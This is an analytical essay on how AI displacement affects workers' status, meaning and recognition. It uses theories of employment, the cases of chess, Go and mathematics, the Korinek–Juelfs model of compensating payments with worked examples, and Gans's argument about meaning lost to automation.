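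In *Employment and Unemployment* (1982), Jahoda distinguished the reason people take jobs, to earn a living, from the hidden functions of employment, which nobody intends. Employment gives the day a timetable, brings people into contact with others outside the family, links them to goals beyond their own, gives them status and identity, and keeps them active. Compulsion was central to the theory. A choir also offers company and a shared goal, but a person who feels low can skip practice, whereas a job gets them out of the house anyway.

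Status is only one of these functions. Displaced workers could lose their daily timetable and the company of others while keeping everyone's respect. A society could also restore the timetable and the company without restoring anyone's rank. The psychologist David Fryer, Jahoda's main critic, argued that unemployment does its damage largely through poverty and insecurity, which stop people from planning their lives. The Marienthal study can't settle whether Jahoda or Fryer is right, because the unemployed people it studied were also very poor. Susskind notes that many later studies find that unemployed people's wellbeing falls by more than their lost income explains.

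Susskind, an economist, separates income from purpose much as Stevenson did, dividing the issue into an economic problem and a meaning problem. But he doubts that work and meaning are as closely tied as the status account requires. When researchers asked adults in seventeen rich countries what gave their lives meaning, 25 per cent mentioned their occupation. In American surveys, only half of workers say they get a sense of identity from their job, and almost 40 per cent of British people think their work makes no meaningful contribution to the world.

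Susskind also notes that ancient Thebes barred from office anyone who had engaged in trade in the previous ten years, and that Aristotle thought an artisan's life was ignoble. Work can therefore give a life meaning without being necessary for it. He points out that every study of unemployment comes from a society organised around work. Nobody knows whether unemployed people would feel the same where most adults had no job.

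Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, examines the reply that displaced people can find meaning elsewhere. The philosopher John Danaher makes a strong version of this reply, arguing that people already achieve excellence, community and status in hobbies and voluntary work, and would do so more if jobs took up less of their time. Scripter accepts that these alternatives are real, but argues that they may not make up for the loss, because people's sources of meaning grow out of their particular histories. A woman who has translated Russian novels for thirty years could come to love rowing, but it would not continue anything she had done before.

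Scripter and Susskind could both be right, because Scripter is writing about a transition in which some people have lost their work while many others still have theirs, and Susskind's doubt concerns a later world in which most people have no work. Scripter's argument also applies better to people in mid-career than to the young. The clearest losses so far are among workers aged 22 to 25, many of whom have had no time to build a life around an occupation. The distribution account's offer of money and time to find something else may suit them better than it suits the translator.

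### Recognition and money

Recognition means that other people treat you as someone whose contribution counts. It is central to *The Tyranny of Merit* (2020), in which the political philosopher Michael Sandel argues that people are producers as well as consumers, and that justice includes a fair chance to contribute to the common good and win esteem for it. He calls this contributive justice. A transfer that replaces lost wages lets people keep buying things, but it does not give them a chance to contribute.

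Sandel blames successful graduates for much of the resentment in rich countries, because they believe they earned their place and look down on people without degrees. In his view, it would not necessarily be unjust for lawyers to fall below nurses in public esteem, but shutting either group out of useful work would be.

He also denies that market pay measures what a person contributes, which helps the distribution account. If pay is not the measure, raising children or looking after a parent may count as a contribution. A displaced programmer with a basic income could do either and deserve esteem without having a job, but the money can't ensure that the programmer's neighbours would give it.

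Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth debated how money relates to recognition in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003). Honneth holds that disputes about money are fundamentally disputes about recognition. A society rewards what it regards as achievement, and it can judge badly. Societies have treated housework as if it weren't work, and pay in a profession has tended to fall when many women entered it. On this view, workers who ask for more money are asking others to value what they do.

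Fraser replies that neither kind of claim reduces to the other. She describes a skilled white man who loses his factory job because of a speculative merger. The pursuit of profit explains his loss, even if nobody looked down on him. She also describes an African American banker on Wall Street who cannot get a taxi to stop for him. His money does not protect him from disrespect. For Fraser, justice requires that people can take part in social life as equals, and for that they need both resources and equal respect from institutions.

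Fraser's description fits the moment of displacement better, because a law firm doesn't need any opinion of paralegals to replace them with cheaper software. Honneth's fits what happens next, when voters decide whether the partners alone should keep the savings. People will then argue about who contributed what, and those not seen as contributors will probably get less.

The two also disagree about which feelings matter. Fraser locates misrecognition in institutions, such as a welfare system that treats single mothers as scroungers. She would not call it an injustice that a programmer is sad because his skill has become common. Honneth starts from people's experience of disrespect, so he can take that sadness more seriously, though he would still have to show that somebody had wronged the programmer. Fraser also warns against relying on transfers alone. Payments aimed only at the poor can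 raise their income but damage their standing by marking them as people who take without giving.

### Chess and Go

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. No human can now compete with the best chess programs, yet human chess has flourished. Kasparov remained the world's top-rated player until he retired in 2005, and the site Chess.com passed 100 million registered members in 2022. The computer scientist Boaz Barak writes in *Math after AI* (Windows on Theory, 2026) that chess "is actually thriving".

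Chess players lost their specialness when machines surpassed them, but they kept almost everything else, including a ranking in which only humans compete. This is the strongest example for the distribution account because it suggests that people can live comfortably with a machine that outperforms them as long as their income and their place among other people are safe.

But chess organisers protect that place by banning players from consulting a computer during a game, and spectators would lose interest without the ban. Few clients would pay a law firm extra for not using software. Chess also never employed many people, and most of those 100 million accounts belong to people who play for fun.

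Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go players in history, reacted differently when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat him four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. He retired in 2019, aged 36, and told the Korean news agency Yonhap that even if he became number one, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated". In 2024 he told The New York Times that he could no longer enjoy the game.

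Lee's remark shows that when people lose their specialness, rank can lose its value too. Being the best human player had been worth the effort to him only because it meant being the best player of any kind. No prize money would have changed that. A defender of the distribution account can reply that Lee is one man who may have had several reasons to stop. He was no longer the top-ranked human by 2019, and he had quarrelled with the Korean players' association. Shin Jin-seo, who became the world's leading player in the years after AlphaGo, trains with AI programs and keeps competing. AI led Lee to stop but helped Shin improve, so the size of this loss depends heavily on why a person did the work.

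### Rentiers and retired people

A rentier lives on income from property. In early nineteenth-century England, a gentleman with enough land had no employer and ranked above nearly everyone who did. Barak notes that Charles Darwin lived on personal wealth while he did his science. Rentiers show that people can have high standing without a wage, and even because they do not need one, which fits the attitude Susskind finds in ancient Greece. Their example also supports giving people shares in the machines.

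If Hirsch is right, shares would help only to a limited extent. Gentlemen ranked high because most people had to work. An equal dividend from AI companies would keep every adult out of poverty, but it would not raise anyone above the rest. Many gentlemen also had duties as magistrates or officers, and their tenants and servants depended on them. So respected rentiers often had what Jahoda thought people get from employment, and we do not know how well they would have done without it.

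People who retire lose several of Jahoda's functions at once, including the timetable, the colleagues and the collective purpose, yet others rarely think they have failed. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2014), in *Changing Identity*, found that long-term unemployed Germans became more satisfied with their lives when they reached retirement, though little else about their days had changed. This suggests that part of the harm of unemployment comes from breaking a social norm about what people of a given age should be doing.

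This gives the distribution account some support, since societies invented retirement and could invent another respectable way of not working. But people retire at about the same age as their friends, so retirement doesn't lower their position among their peers. A 40-year-old who lives on a generous payment while his friends all still work is in a different situation, at least until enough of them have stopped working too.

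### Mathematicians in 2026

Mathematics provides a closer test because AI overtook people whose pay was largely safe. A tenured professor has a permanent post, and Barak explains that universities mostly let a scholar's peers judge the work. In *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, Pagel (2026) used Wikipedia's list of unsolved problems to count how many famous ones were solved each year. About three a year were solved from 2015 to 2025, none with AI. In 2026, 13 were solved, all with AI, including the Riemann hypothesis in November, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) wonders whether that proof was mathematics' "Move 37", the AlphaGo move that became famous in its match against Lee.

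Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who is excited about AI, sorted his colleagues' reactions to it by the stages of grief in Xena's *To grieve, or not to grieve?* (2026). A lecturer who works on fluids found the solution of the field's famous Navier–Stokes problem "extremely depressing". A doctoral student got stuck on one step of a proof, watched ChatGPT do it on the first attempt, and wondered what the point of it all was. Peter Scholze, a winner of the Fields Medal, has vowed never to use AI. Baker, who uses it constantly and calls it a fantastic tool, wrote that the Navier–Stokes solution should have felt like a triumph and instead felt "like an indescribable loss".

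Dana Moshkovitz's case shows most clearly what knowledge workers have lost. She is a complexity theorist married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. In October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which she had been working towards for as long as he had known her. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that their nine-year-old son taunted her that a robot had solved the problem she had worked on for her "whole career". In November a paper whose main ideas came from AI settled another problem, about the cheapest way to connect a network, on which she had spent roughly two years (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

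Aaronson mentions two consolations for Moshkovitz. She had always believed the conjecture was true, while many colleagues doubted it, and everyone in her field who cared about such problems is now "in the same boat". The second consoles her only about her rank. If a rival had proved the conjecture, she would have dropped behind the rival. Because a machine proved it, her place among complexity theorists is much as it was, but neither she nor anyone else can now be the person who proves it.

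Baker thinks that what many mathematicians really value is "the sense of illumination" that comes with proving something new. This is a pleasure in the activity and doesn't quite match any of the four losses. The mathematician Michael Harris, writing in Boston Review, recalls that his colleague Pierre Deligne chose the career when he learned that "one could earn one's living by playing". Baker's colleague Josephine Yu described another loss. When she does research, she feels in conversation with people from thousands of years of mathematics, and she expects that machines talking to machines will now dominate it. She compared AI-written mathematics to an album of AI-generated songs by her favourite band, which she would not buy. Jahoda would have understood her grief, which is partly about losing company that a salary doesn't replace.

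Rank within mathematics is changing too. Mathematicians have given much of the credit for a result to whoever proved it first, but *Mathematics of the Future* (Etingof and Gerovitch, 2026) reports that AI can produce a decent result within an hour, so a list of papers no longer shows how able its author is. It recommends that departments judge people more by talks, discussion and oral examination. Terence Tao, quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026), wants less emphasis on being first and more on explaining proofs well. Cynics say that mathematicians are moving the goalposts. Buzzard answers that the prize-winning theorems had always brought new understanding. Either way, a profession can agree on a new way to rank its members, and those who explain well will rise while some fast problem-solvers fall. This again redistributes rank but does not reduce the loss of specialness.

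The distribution account has good replies. Baker and Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, both observe that the most frightened people are students and researchers without permanent posts, whose livelihoods are at risk. Much of the anger is also about ownership. Baker objects that OpenAI used millions of dollars' worth of computing on models nobody outside the company could use, and that much of the news coverage left out Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had contributed key ideas. He fears that research will come to depend on who can afford the machines. Harris calculates that the combined market value of AI mathematics ventures would pay for 200 doctoral students a year for 500 years. American mathematics had just lost 200 places to cuts in a single year.

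Money, credit or access could resolve all of these complaints except Yu's. Nobody knows how common her reaction is, because mathematicians who write publicly about their grief are not a random sample. Barak reports feeling both excitement and grief. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that the anxiety is legitimate but "attached to the wrong loss", because the product of the work was human understanding and theorems were only what the work left behind. If he is right, mathematicians can keep doing the part that matters, as long as someone keeps paying them for it.

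The tenured mathematicians' distress still counts against the claim that people fear only for their livelihood. But these mathematicians kept their jobs, titles, students and salaries, so their case tests almost only the loss of specialness. A displaced paralegal also loses her job and colleagues, so the mathematicians' case doesn't show how she would feel if her income were fully replaced.

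## How much income would make up for a lost job

A worker who loses a job loses the pay and the non-pay benefits, but she gets her time back. Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, and Megan Juelfs, then at its business school, model all three in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). Their model can express both accounts of displacement. A payment can fully make up for losing a job if its non-pay benefits are small, but no payment can if they are large enough. They did not fit the model to data, so dollar figures can only illustrate how it behaves.

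### Pay against free time

In the simplest version, a person's wellbeing depends on what she consumes and on her leisure:

wellbeing = u(c − c₀) + v(1 − ℓ)

Here c is her yearly consumption, c₀ is the least she needs to survive, and ℓ is the share of her available time that she spends working. The functions u and v convert consumption and leisure into wellbeing. Each extra dollar or free hour adds less wellbeing than the one before. She can spend wℓ + T, where w is what she would earn if she worked all her available time and T is her income from anything else, such as shares or a state benefit.

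An hour of work is worth doing if the pay adds more to her wellbeing than the lost leisure takes away. The reservation wage is the lowest wage at which even the first hour is worth it:

reservation wage = v′(1) / u′(T − c₀)

The numerator is how much she values the first bit of leisure she gives up, and the denominator is how much she values an extra dollar when she lives on T alone. As T rises, an extra dollar matters less to her, so it takes a higher wage to get her to work.

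Consider an accountant who would earn 120,000 dollars a year if she worked every hour she could. Suppose c₀ is zero, u is the logarithm of her consumption, and v is half the logarithm of her share of free time. With no other income, she works two-thirds of her available time and earns 80,000. If she also receives 120,000 a year whether or not she works, she works one-third of the time. If that payment is 240,000, she stops working.

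AI may lower w, what she can earn, and raise T, her other income, if she owns shares or the state sends her part of the gains. She is better off if the second effect outweighs the first. But if her pay and other income together fall below c₀, she starves. Korinek and Juelfs include this case because nothing in a free market guarantees that wages cover the cost of staying alive. For someone close to that point, Chiang's claim that people mainly fear for their livelihood is right.

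### Who stops working first

Korinek and Juelfs then imagine a planner who allocates all work and income and weighs everyone's wellbeing equally. The planner gives everyone the same income, because an extra dollar does the most good for whoever has the least. The planner assigns work only to people whose productivity exceeds a threshold, which rises as the economy gets richer.

Suppose the accountant shares an economy with a clerk who has the same tastes but could produce at most 40,000 a year. Without machines, both work, and each consumes about 53,300. Once machines produce 80,000 a year, the planner lets the clerk stop working. The accountant still works two-thirds of her time and produces another 80,000, so each consumes 80,000. She stops working only when machines produce 480,000, or 240,000 per person.

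The clerk stops working first because his leisure is worth as much per hour as the accountant's, while his work produces a third as much. Korinek and Juelfs contrast this with welfare systems that push people with low productivity into work. The result also leaves the clerk happier than the accountant, since he has the same income and more free time. The economist Ben Charoenwong, who discussed the paper at a 2023 webinar, called this a little "strange" (Charoenwong, in *Discussion of "Preparing for the (non-existent?) future of work"*).

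The planner chooses who stops working first based on how productive workers are after the machines arrive. If AI can do most of a paralegal's work but little of a cleaner's, the planner may let the paralegal stop before the cleaner. Korinek and Juelfs expect that skilled workers' wages could fall as unskilled workers' wages have in recent decades.

Transfers can also help people who keep working. People with other income offer fewer hours, which makes labour scarcer and raises wages, and better-off workers care more about good working conditions. But the wage gain depends on human labour still being scarce. In Restrepo's economy, where an hour of work is worth the compute it saves, fewer human hours would not raise pay.

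### The compensating payment

So far the accountant has worked only for money. Korinek and Juelfs add a third term, x(a), for the wellbeing she gets from the job's non-pay benefits, such as identity, meaning and structure. They assume that this term is proportional to the time she works. It can be negative if the work is dangerous or miserable.

The compensating payment is the income that would leave her exactly as well off without the job as with it. Korinek and Juelfs write it as z. If the accountant has no other income, and wellbeing rises with the logarithm of income, it works out as:

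z = pay × e^(a − d)

The payment that would make up for a worker's lost job is her salary times e^(a − d), where d is the wellbeing she loses by giving up leisure to work, a is the wellbeing she gets from the job's non-pay benefits, and e is about 2.718. If she works two-thirds of her time, d is about 0.55. If she earns 80,000 and the job gives her nothing but money, a is zero and the payment is about 46,200, which is less than her salary because she gets her time back. The payment rises to about 59,300 if a is 0.25 and about 97,700 if a is 0.75.

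Her salary is therefore rarely the right payment. It is about 20,700 dollars too much in the second case and about 17,700 dollars too little in the third. Korinek and Juelfs prove that the right payment is always above zero, since she would not have been working unless the job made her better off. They also prove that it is always below her pay when the job has no benefits besides pay.

The payment that would make up for losing a job may not be enough to make someone resign from one. If the accountant who works only for money received 46,200 a year and could keep her job, she would still choose to work just over half her time.

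Korinek and Juelfs suspect that, for most people, the payment needed to make up for losing their job is less than their pay. They cite Gallup's finding that nearly 85 per cent of employees worldwide, and 65 per cent in the United States, are not engaged in their work. This is weak evidence, because a bored employee may still rely on her job to structure her day and to give her an answer when strangers ask what she does, as Jahoda's theory predicts.

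Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, proposes a rival formula:

payment = pay + (benefits of work − the same benefits outside work) / value of a dollar

In this version a dollar is worth the same to rich and poor, and free time is worth nothing. Someone who works only for money would therefore need her full pay to give up her job. In Jacobs's own survey, such workers typically asked for less than their full pay, which fits Korinek and Juelfs's formula better.

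But Jacobs improves on their model by counting the benefits that people can get outside work. Suppose the accountant whose job gives her an a of 0.75 could get 0.35 of that 0.75 from volunteering and from living in a society that respected people without jobs. In the logarithmic formula, her payment would fall from 97,700 to about 68,900. A government could spend less on compensation by making life without a job better.

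### When no sum is enough

The logarithm has no upper limit, so a large enough payment always makes up for the lost job. Other assumptions about money do not guarantee this. Suppose the wellbeing that money brings is −1/c, with c in thousands of dollars. Korinek and Juelfs use a curve of this shape to estimate from American inequality how much society favours the rich. At 80,000 dollars, −1/c is −0.0125. It approaches zero as the accountant gets richer but never reaches it, so more money always adds less than 0.0125.

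If a − d is 0.01, the payment z must satisfy −1/z = −1/80 + 0.01, which gives 400,000 dollars. If a − d is 0.0125 or more, no payment is large enough to make up for the lost job.

An a − d of 0.01 represents a different amount on this curve than on the logarithmic one. To compare them, we can convert the job's net benefit (its non-pay benefits minus the value of lost leisure) into dollars, using the value of an extra dollar to someone earning $80,000.

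| Net benefit of the job | Payment, logarithmic curve | Payment, −1/c curve |
|---|---|---|
| −$24,000 | $59,300 | $61,500 |
| $16,000 | $97,700 | $100,000 |
| $64,000 | $178,000 | $400,000 |
| $80,000 | $217,500 | no sum suffices |

For most plausible jobs, the choice of curve hardly matters. The two curves differ much only for people who value the rest of their job nearly as much as the pay, as Lee Sedol may have.

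Evidence about happiness favours using the logarithm of income. Stevenson, in *What Is There to Fear in a Post AGI World*, reports that life satisfaction rises in line with it, both within and between countries, with no clear point at which the rise stops. She adds that such a point could still exist. On the surveys' scale it must, because nobody can answer higher than ten.

Stevenson also finds that a sense of meaning does not follow income in the same way. In data from 132 countries, people in poorer nations were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose, although the difference disappears after allowing for religion. This exposes a limit of the model, which adds money, leisure and the job's benefits into a single total. By that total, the accountant who receives 97,700 is as well off as before, but she has more money and less purpose. People who hold the status account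 can accept the calculation and still say that she has not regained what she lost. The economist Ioana Marinescu likewise expects income to be easier to replace than a job's contribution to meaning (Marinescu, in *Comments on Betsey Stevenson's article*).

A payment that is enough for one person may also be more than a society can afford to pay everyone. Suppose workers used to earn 60 out of an output of 100, and machines now produce 200 without them. Paying each worker 74 per cent of her old pay (the 59,300 figure) would take 44 of the 200, and paying 122 per cent (the 97,700 figure) would take 73. Paying five times her old pay (the 400,000 figure) would take 300, which is more than the economy produces.

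### Working for nothing

Once jobs have non-pay benefits, the planner no longer decides who works by productivity alone. The people who stop first are those with both low productivity and low job satisfaction. Above a certain level of benefit, productivity stops mattering. Korinek and Juelfs write this threshold as:

α₀ = v′(1) / x′(0)

α is the amount of benefit a person gets from a given amount of work. The threshold α₀ is the value of the first bit of leisure she gives up, divided by the value to her of the first bit of the job's benefits. If her α is above α₀, her first hour at work is better for her than an hour of leisure, even if it produces nothing, so the planner would never phase out her work completely, however rich the economy became.

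Anyone whose compensating payment exceeds her pay is above the threshold, including the accountant who needs 97,700. The paper's appendix also states the reverse, that everyone above the threshold needs more than her pay, but this does not follow, because the threshold concerns only the first hour of work and the payment concerns the whole job. Someone might prefer five hours a week at the office to five more hours at home and still need less than her full salary to give up a 40-hour week.

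In *Anton Korinek*, an interview by Sablik (2025) for the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond, Korinek said that if robots could do all human work for a penny a day, people who cared a lot about the meaning of their work would do it for the same pay, which is essentially volunteering. He pointed out that many retired people already volunteer and are happy doing it. In the case he describes, nobody would need a government programme to keep them working.

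The argument assumes that someone would hire them. A law firm might not want a lawyer even at a penny a day, because she would still need a desk and supervision, and minimum wage laws forbid this anyway. Her enjoyment of the job can protect it only if she can accept lower pay. Otherwise the firm has no reason to consider her enjoyment when it compares her salary with the price of software. So firms may automate jobs in a different order than the planner would choose. O'Neill and colleagues found that some of the jobs now exposed to AI are among the most satisfying.

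### When to pay people to work

For Korinek and Juelfs, the existence of non-pay benefits does not by itself justify paying people to work. A person who knows what her job gives her will take it into account when she decides whether to work. A subsidy makes sense only if her work benefits other people or if she underestimates what it does for her. They derive the right amount:

subsidy = { ᾱx̄′(ā) + [αx′(a) − α̂x′(â)] } / u′(c)

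The first term is what her work adds to a benefit that everybody shares, such as social connections or political stability. The square brackets contain the true benefit of the work to her minus the benefit she thinks it has (marked with hats). Dividing by u′(c), the value to her of an extra dollar, converts the result into money.

Suppose a year of full-time work adds 0.05 to other people's wellbeing, and the worker overlooks 0.02 of her own benefit. On the logarithmic curve, if she consumes 80,000 dollars a year, the subsidy is 0.07 × 80,000, or 5,600 dollars. If she consumes 160,000, the subsidy is 11,200, because each extra dollar then adds less to her wellbeing. A society that wanted to keep people in work for these reasons would have to pay larger subsidies as it got richer.

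Benefits that the worker gets herself, and judges correctly, cancel out of the formula. A lawyer's love of the law may raise without limit the payment needed to compensate her for losing her job, yet give the state no reason to subsidise that job. This is a problem for anyone who wants to protect jobs because they give people an identity. They could answer that employers decide who is displaced, so the lawyer never gets to weigh her own benefits. That is a good answer when she can't keep her job by taking a pay cut, but it depends on how labour markets work, which the formula leaves out.

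Korinek and Juelfs note that when someone works hard to gain status, other people lose it. Her work then harms others, so the first term is negative and the formula gives a tax. If a year of her work took 0.05 from other people's wellbeing by pushing them down the ranking, the tax would be 4,000 dollars. If it added 0.05 by giving her colleagues company, the subsidy would be 4,000 dollars. If it did both, there would be no tax or subsidy. In this model, the status people get from work is a reason to tax it and the community they get is a reason to subsidize it, though the two can sound like the same argument for keeping people employed.

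The tax may not apply to recognition, because treating one person as a contributor need not lower anyone else's standing. But recognition may depend on a norm that everyone of working age should have a job. Each additional worker could then strengthen that norm and make life slightly worse for people without jobs. Korinek and Juelfs do not include this effect, which would weaken the case for a subsidy.

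*Work, Wellbeing, and Choice* (2026), a review of the evidence, also weakens the case for community. It concludes that social connectedness does not seem to be an independent benefit of paid work. When unemployed people see less of others, the review attributes this mostly to their poverty and lost standing. If so, a transfer and some respect would achieve much of what a subsidised office is meant to achieve.

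The term for what workers overlook raises a different difficulty. Korinek and Juelfs imagine one man who spends his days lonely and would be happier with a job's regular schedule, and another who believes work is critical to his happiness but would be happier spending more time with his family. The first should get a subsidy for working and the second should pay a tax, but an official could not easily use a workforce survey to tell them apart, and either man might resent the attempt.

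Korinek and Juelfs think public support for jobs may be desirable during a transition, but they expect that in the long run society could provide the shared benefits of work more efficiently in other ways. In slides for a talk, they warn that proposals to preserve work often reflect status quo bias, because their supporters do not explain why work needs preserving (Korinek and Juelfs 2023).

### What the model takes as given

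The planner is willing to share everything, but real governments are not. Korinek and Juelfs calculate how much more a planner would have to care about well-off Americans than poor ones to justify the gap between them. A person at the 90th percentile consumes about four times as much as one at the 10th. On the −1/c curve, a planner would choose that division only if they cared 16 times as much about the richer person.

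Charoenwong notes that the paper leaves out the politics of getting such policies passed. The model treats T, a person's income from sources other than work, as given, although that income depends on who owns the machines. It is also static, so nobody in it responds to taxes by investing less in robots or by choosing not to train for a skilled job. Korinek and Juelfs acknowledge that the planner's solution ignores incentives. The accountant would receive the same income whether or not she worked, so the planner would have to order her to work.

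Korinek's later work takes up some of these problems. Korinek and Lockwood, in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, point out that governments rely mainly on taxing labour income, so their revenue may shrink just when people most need redistribution. Korinek and Stiglitz (2026), in *Steering Technological Progress*, examine how governments could guide innovation towards technology that raises demand for workers. They find that steering innovation is more valuable when the safety net is less efficient. It also becomes more valuable as the value of labour falls, but only up to a point, after which redistribution is the better policy.

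The model also holds people's preferences fixed, including how much they value a job and how much money adds to their wellbeing. But Korinek and Juelfs think that retired people do well without work partly because societies tell them they have earned their rest. If societies came to tell everyone the same, the compensating payment would fall. Norms can also change in ways that lower wellbeing. Marinescu notes that American women's life satisfaction declined over decades in which their economic position improved, and suggests that one reason may be the expectation that they succeed at both career and family.

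The model also leaves out whether anyone needs the work. The accountant gets the same benefit from an hour of bookkeeping whether a client depends on it or a machine could do it instantly. Unless her clients prefer a human, that is hard to believe. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans 2026) assumes instead that an invention can by itself remove the meaning of a task. If so, volunteering for a penny a day might restore her timetable but not her sense of purpose, and the compensating payment would understate the harm to colleagues who kept their jobs.

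Finally, the payment is based on a job that someone has. A graduate who has never had an offer has no salary to multiply and no experience of what the work would have given her. To compensate her, a government would have to guess which job she would have had and how much she would have liked it.

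## What happens to the value of human work when a machine can do it

Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argues that workers lose some of the meaning of their work as soon as a machine can do it. If he is right, many people will suffer from AI while keeping their jobs and salaries. Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, expects customers to pay more for things because a person made them, once machines have made nearly everything else cheap. That demand would give displaced workers other jobs to move into.

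### A machine that nobody uses

Gans models workers who care not only about pay but also about whether their work is useful and whether their own performance makes a difference. A hospital translator who puts doctors' instructions into Portuguese does useful work, since patients need the instructions, and she makes a difference, since they get them because she is there. Once a machine can write the same text, patients need the instructions as much as before, but they could get them without her. She then makes less of a difference, even if the hospital never uses the machine. She is no longer needed as she was, though her rank and her colleagues' respect may not change.

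Who bears the loss depends on whether wages adjust. Suppose, with invented figures, that the translator could earn 80,000 dollars a year in a job where anyone else would do just as well, and that making a difference at the hospital is worth 15,000 a year to her. She will then work at the hospital for as little as 65,000. Once the machine is available, she loses that 15,000 benefit and will not stay for less than 80,000. The machine costs 90,000 a year, so the hospital does not want to buy it.

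| Her pay before the machine | Her pay after | Her loss | Hospital's extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $65,000 | $80,000 | $0 | $15,000 |
| $72,000 | $80,000 | $7,000 | $8,000 |
| $85,000 | $85,000 | $15,000 | $0 |

If the hospital was paying the least she would accept, it now pays 15,000 more for the same translations and she is no worse off. If an old contract pays her 85,000, she stays at the same salary and bears the whole loss. Economists call the difference between her pay and the least she would accept a rent. It limits how much of the loss can fall on her, because she would quit if she had to bear more. At 72,000 her rent is 7,000, so the hospital has to raise her pay by the other 8,000 to keep her.

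The mathematicians who grieved in 2026 resemble the translator on the old contract. Universities are unlikely to raise professors' salaries because a mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with AI, so professors would probably not be compensated for their loss.

The estimate of the harm also depends on when it is made. If we ignore the value of her free time, the translator who earns 85,000 would have needed 100,000 to give up her job before the machine existed, but only 85,000 afterwards. A government that calculated her compensation after the invention would miss the 15,000 difference.

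Now suppose the machine costs 70,000 instead of 90,000. It costs more than a translator who would accept 65,000, but less than one who needs 80,000. The hospital replaces her, though it would have kept her if the machine did not exist.

### How a harmful invention can make money

A developer usually sells access to its machine, and Gans shows that the fee can include the value of the meaning that the invention destroyed. Suppose the translation machine costs 60,000 a year to run and the equivalent of another 10,000 a year to develop. The hospital used to get its translations for 65,000, so a machine that costs 70,000 in all is a waste of money.

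But the hospital can no longer get its translations for 65,000. Without the machine it would have to pay the translator 80,000, so the developer can charge up to 20,000 on top of the running cost. At the maximum fee, the developer keeps 10,000 a year after recovering the cost of development, and the hospital is 15,000 worse off. The translator takes the other job and is as well off as before. The three together therefore lose 5,000 a year, even though the machine is profitable for its developer. The hospital gains nothing by boycotting the machine, because the translator wants 80,000 whether or not the hospital buys it.

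This works only if wages respond to the loss of meaning. If a contract fixes the translator's pay at 85,000, the hospital compares the machine's price with 85,000 both before and after the invention. The developer then earns nothing from the lost meaning, and the translator bears the loss until the hospital replaces her.

Gans also finds that developers will give extra weight to tasks that lose their meaning once a machine can do them. A billing clerk at the same hospital, for example, earns 75,000 and values the difference he makes at 5,000. Once a machine can do his work, he too needs 80,000 to stay. If both machines cost the same to run, the developer can charge 20,000 for either. Yet replacing the clerk would save 15,000 a year in running costs, while replacing the translator would save only 5,000. If the translation machine were slightly cheaper to develop, the developer would choose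 it. The market can therefore favour automating the more meaningful, lower-paid job.

Some employers never buy the machine. A small clinic, for example, may be unable to afford to install it. The clinic's translator still knows that a machine could do her work, so either she or the clinic bears a loss. The developer neither pays for that loss nor earns anything from it. Economists call a loss that falls on people outside a deal an externality. A hospital that built its own machine would have no more reason than an outside company to consider the clinic's loss.

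In an earlier version of the abstract, Gans argued that a developer might gain from demonstrating a machine publicly before selling access to it, because the demonstration itself makes it less worthwhile to have a person do the work. He wrote that better quality improves output, while greater public prominence only weakens human work. The current abstract does not mention demonstrations. If the earlier argument holds, a company that exaggerates what its software can do may harm workers as much as an honest one, until somebody tests the software.

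Whether such an invention does more harm than good depends on how much money it saves and how much workers elsewhere lose. In the example, the machine is barely cheaper to run than the translator was to employ. If it cost 20,000 to run, the hospital, the translator and the developer would together be 35,000 better off, even after counting her lost meaning. The externality could still reverse this. If three clinics could not install the machine, and each had a translator who lost 15,000, the gain would become a loss of 10,000.

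In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI might displace many people without making the economy much richer, but he called this a "pretty narrow window". If so, the clearest cases where automation is profitable but harmful may not last long. People would still lose the meaning they found in work, but society would have much more to compensate them with.

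### What happens when people let AI write

The closest experiments vary how people use AI, or what they believe it made. Yidan Yin of Penn State and three colleagues at the University of Southern California ran one, published in Scientific Reports in March 2026. According to Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds*, the participants worked in human resources, communications and management, and did two short writing tasks like those in their jobs.

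In *斜杠青年和工牌，谁能给AI时代打工人一份“体面”？*, the Chinese essayist 防冷涂的蜡 (2026) describes an experiment with 269 people and an additional survey of 270. In the experiment's first task, one group wrote without AI, another worked with AI on their own ideas, and a third copied and pasted what AI produced. In the second, everyone wrote without AI. After each task, participants rated their confidence in their ability, how meaningful the work was and how far the result felt like their own.

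After the first task, people who had pasted AI's text felt nearly 20 per cent less ownership than people who had written by hand. Their confidence and sense of meaning were nearly 10 per cent lower. But they enjoyed the task and liked the result more, by up to 29 per cent. People who had worked on their own ideas with AI scored about the same as those who had written by hand.

When everyone went back to writing without AI, confidence and sense of meaning stayed low among the people who had pasted AI text. They were 21 per cent less satisfied with what they had written than people who had worked without AI both times. Yin thinks that pasting makes employees "feel like they're not needed", because they see AI do the task well.

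In the second task, the pasters resembled Gans's translator, since they were doing the work themselves and had just watched a machine do it. But the experiment had no group from a world without the machine. By 2026 the people who wrote by hand presumably also knew that a chatbot could write a memo. Any loss from that knowledge would have affected every group, so comparing the groups can't measure it. The collaborators also saw what AI could do, and they showed no measurable loss. Doing the thinking may protect people's sense of meaning even when a machine could have done it, at least in an experiment that took under half an hour.

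In a second study, with 408 participants, Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Performance*, also found that using AI reduced meaning and ownership. The effect was weaker among people highly satisfied with their jobs. This counts slightly against Gans's view, because one might expect people who get more from their work to have more to lose. Perhaps satisfied workers find meaning in other parts of their jobs, so one task matters less to them.

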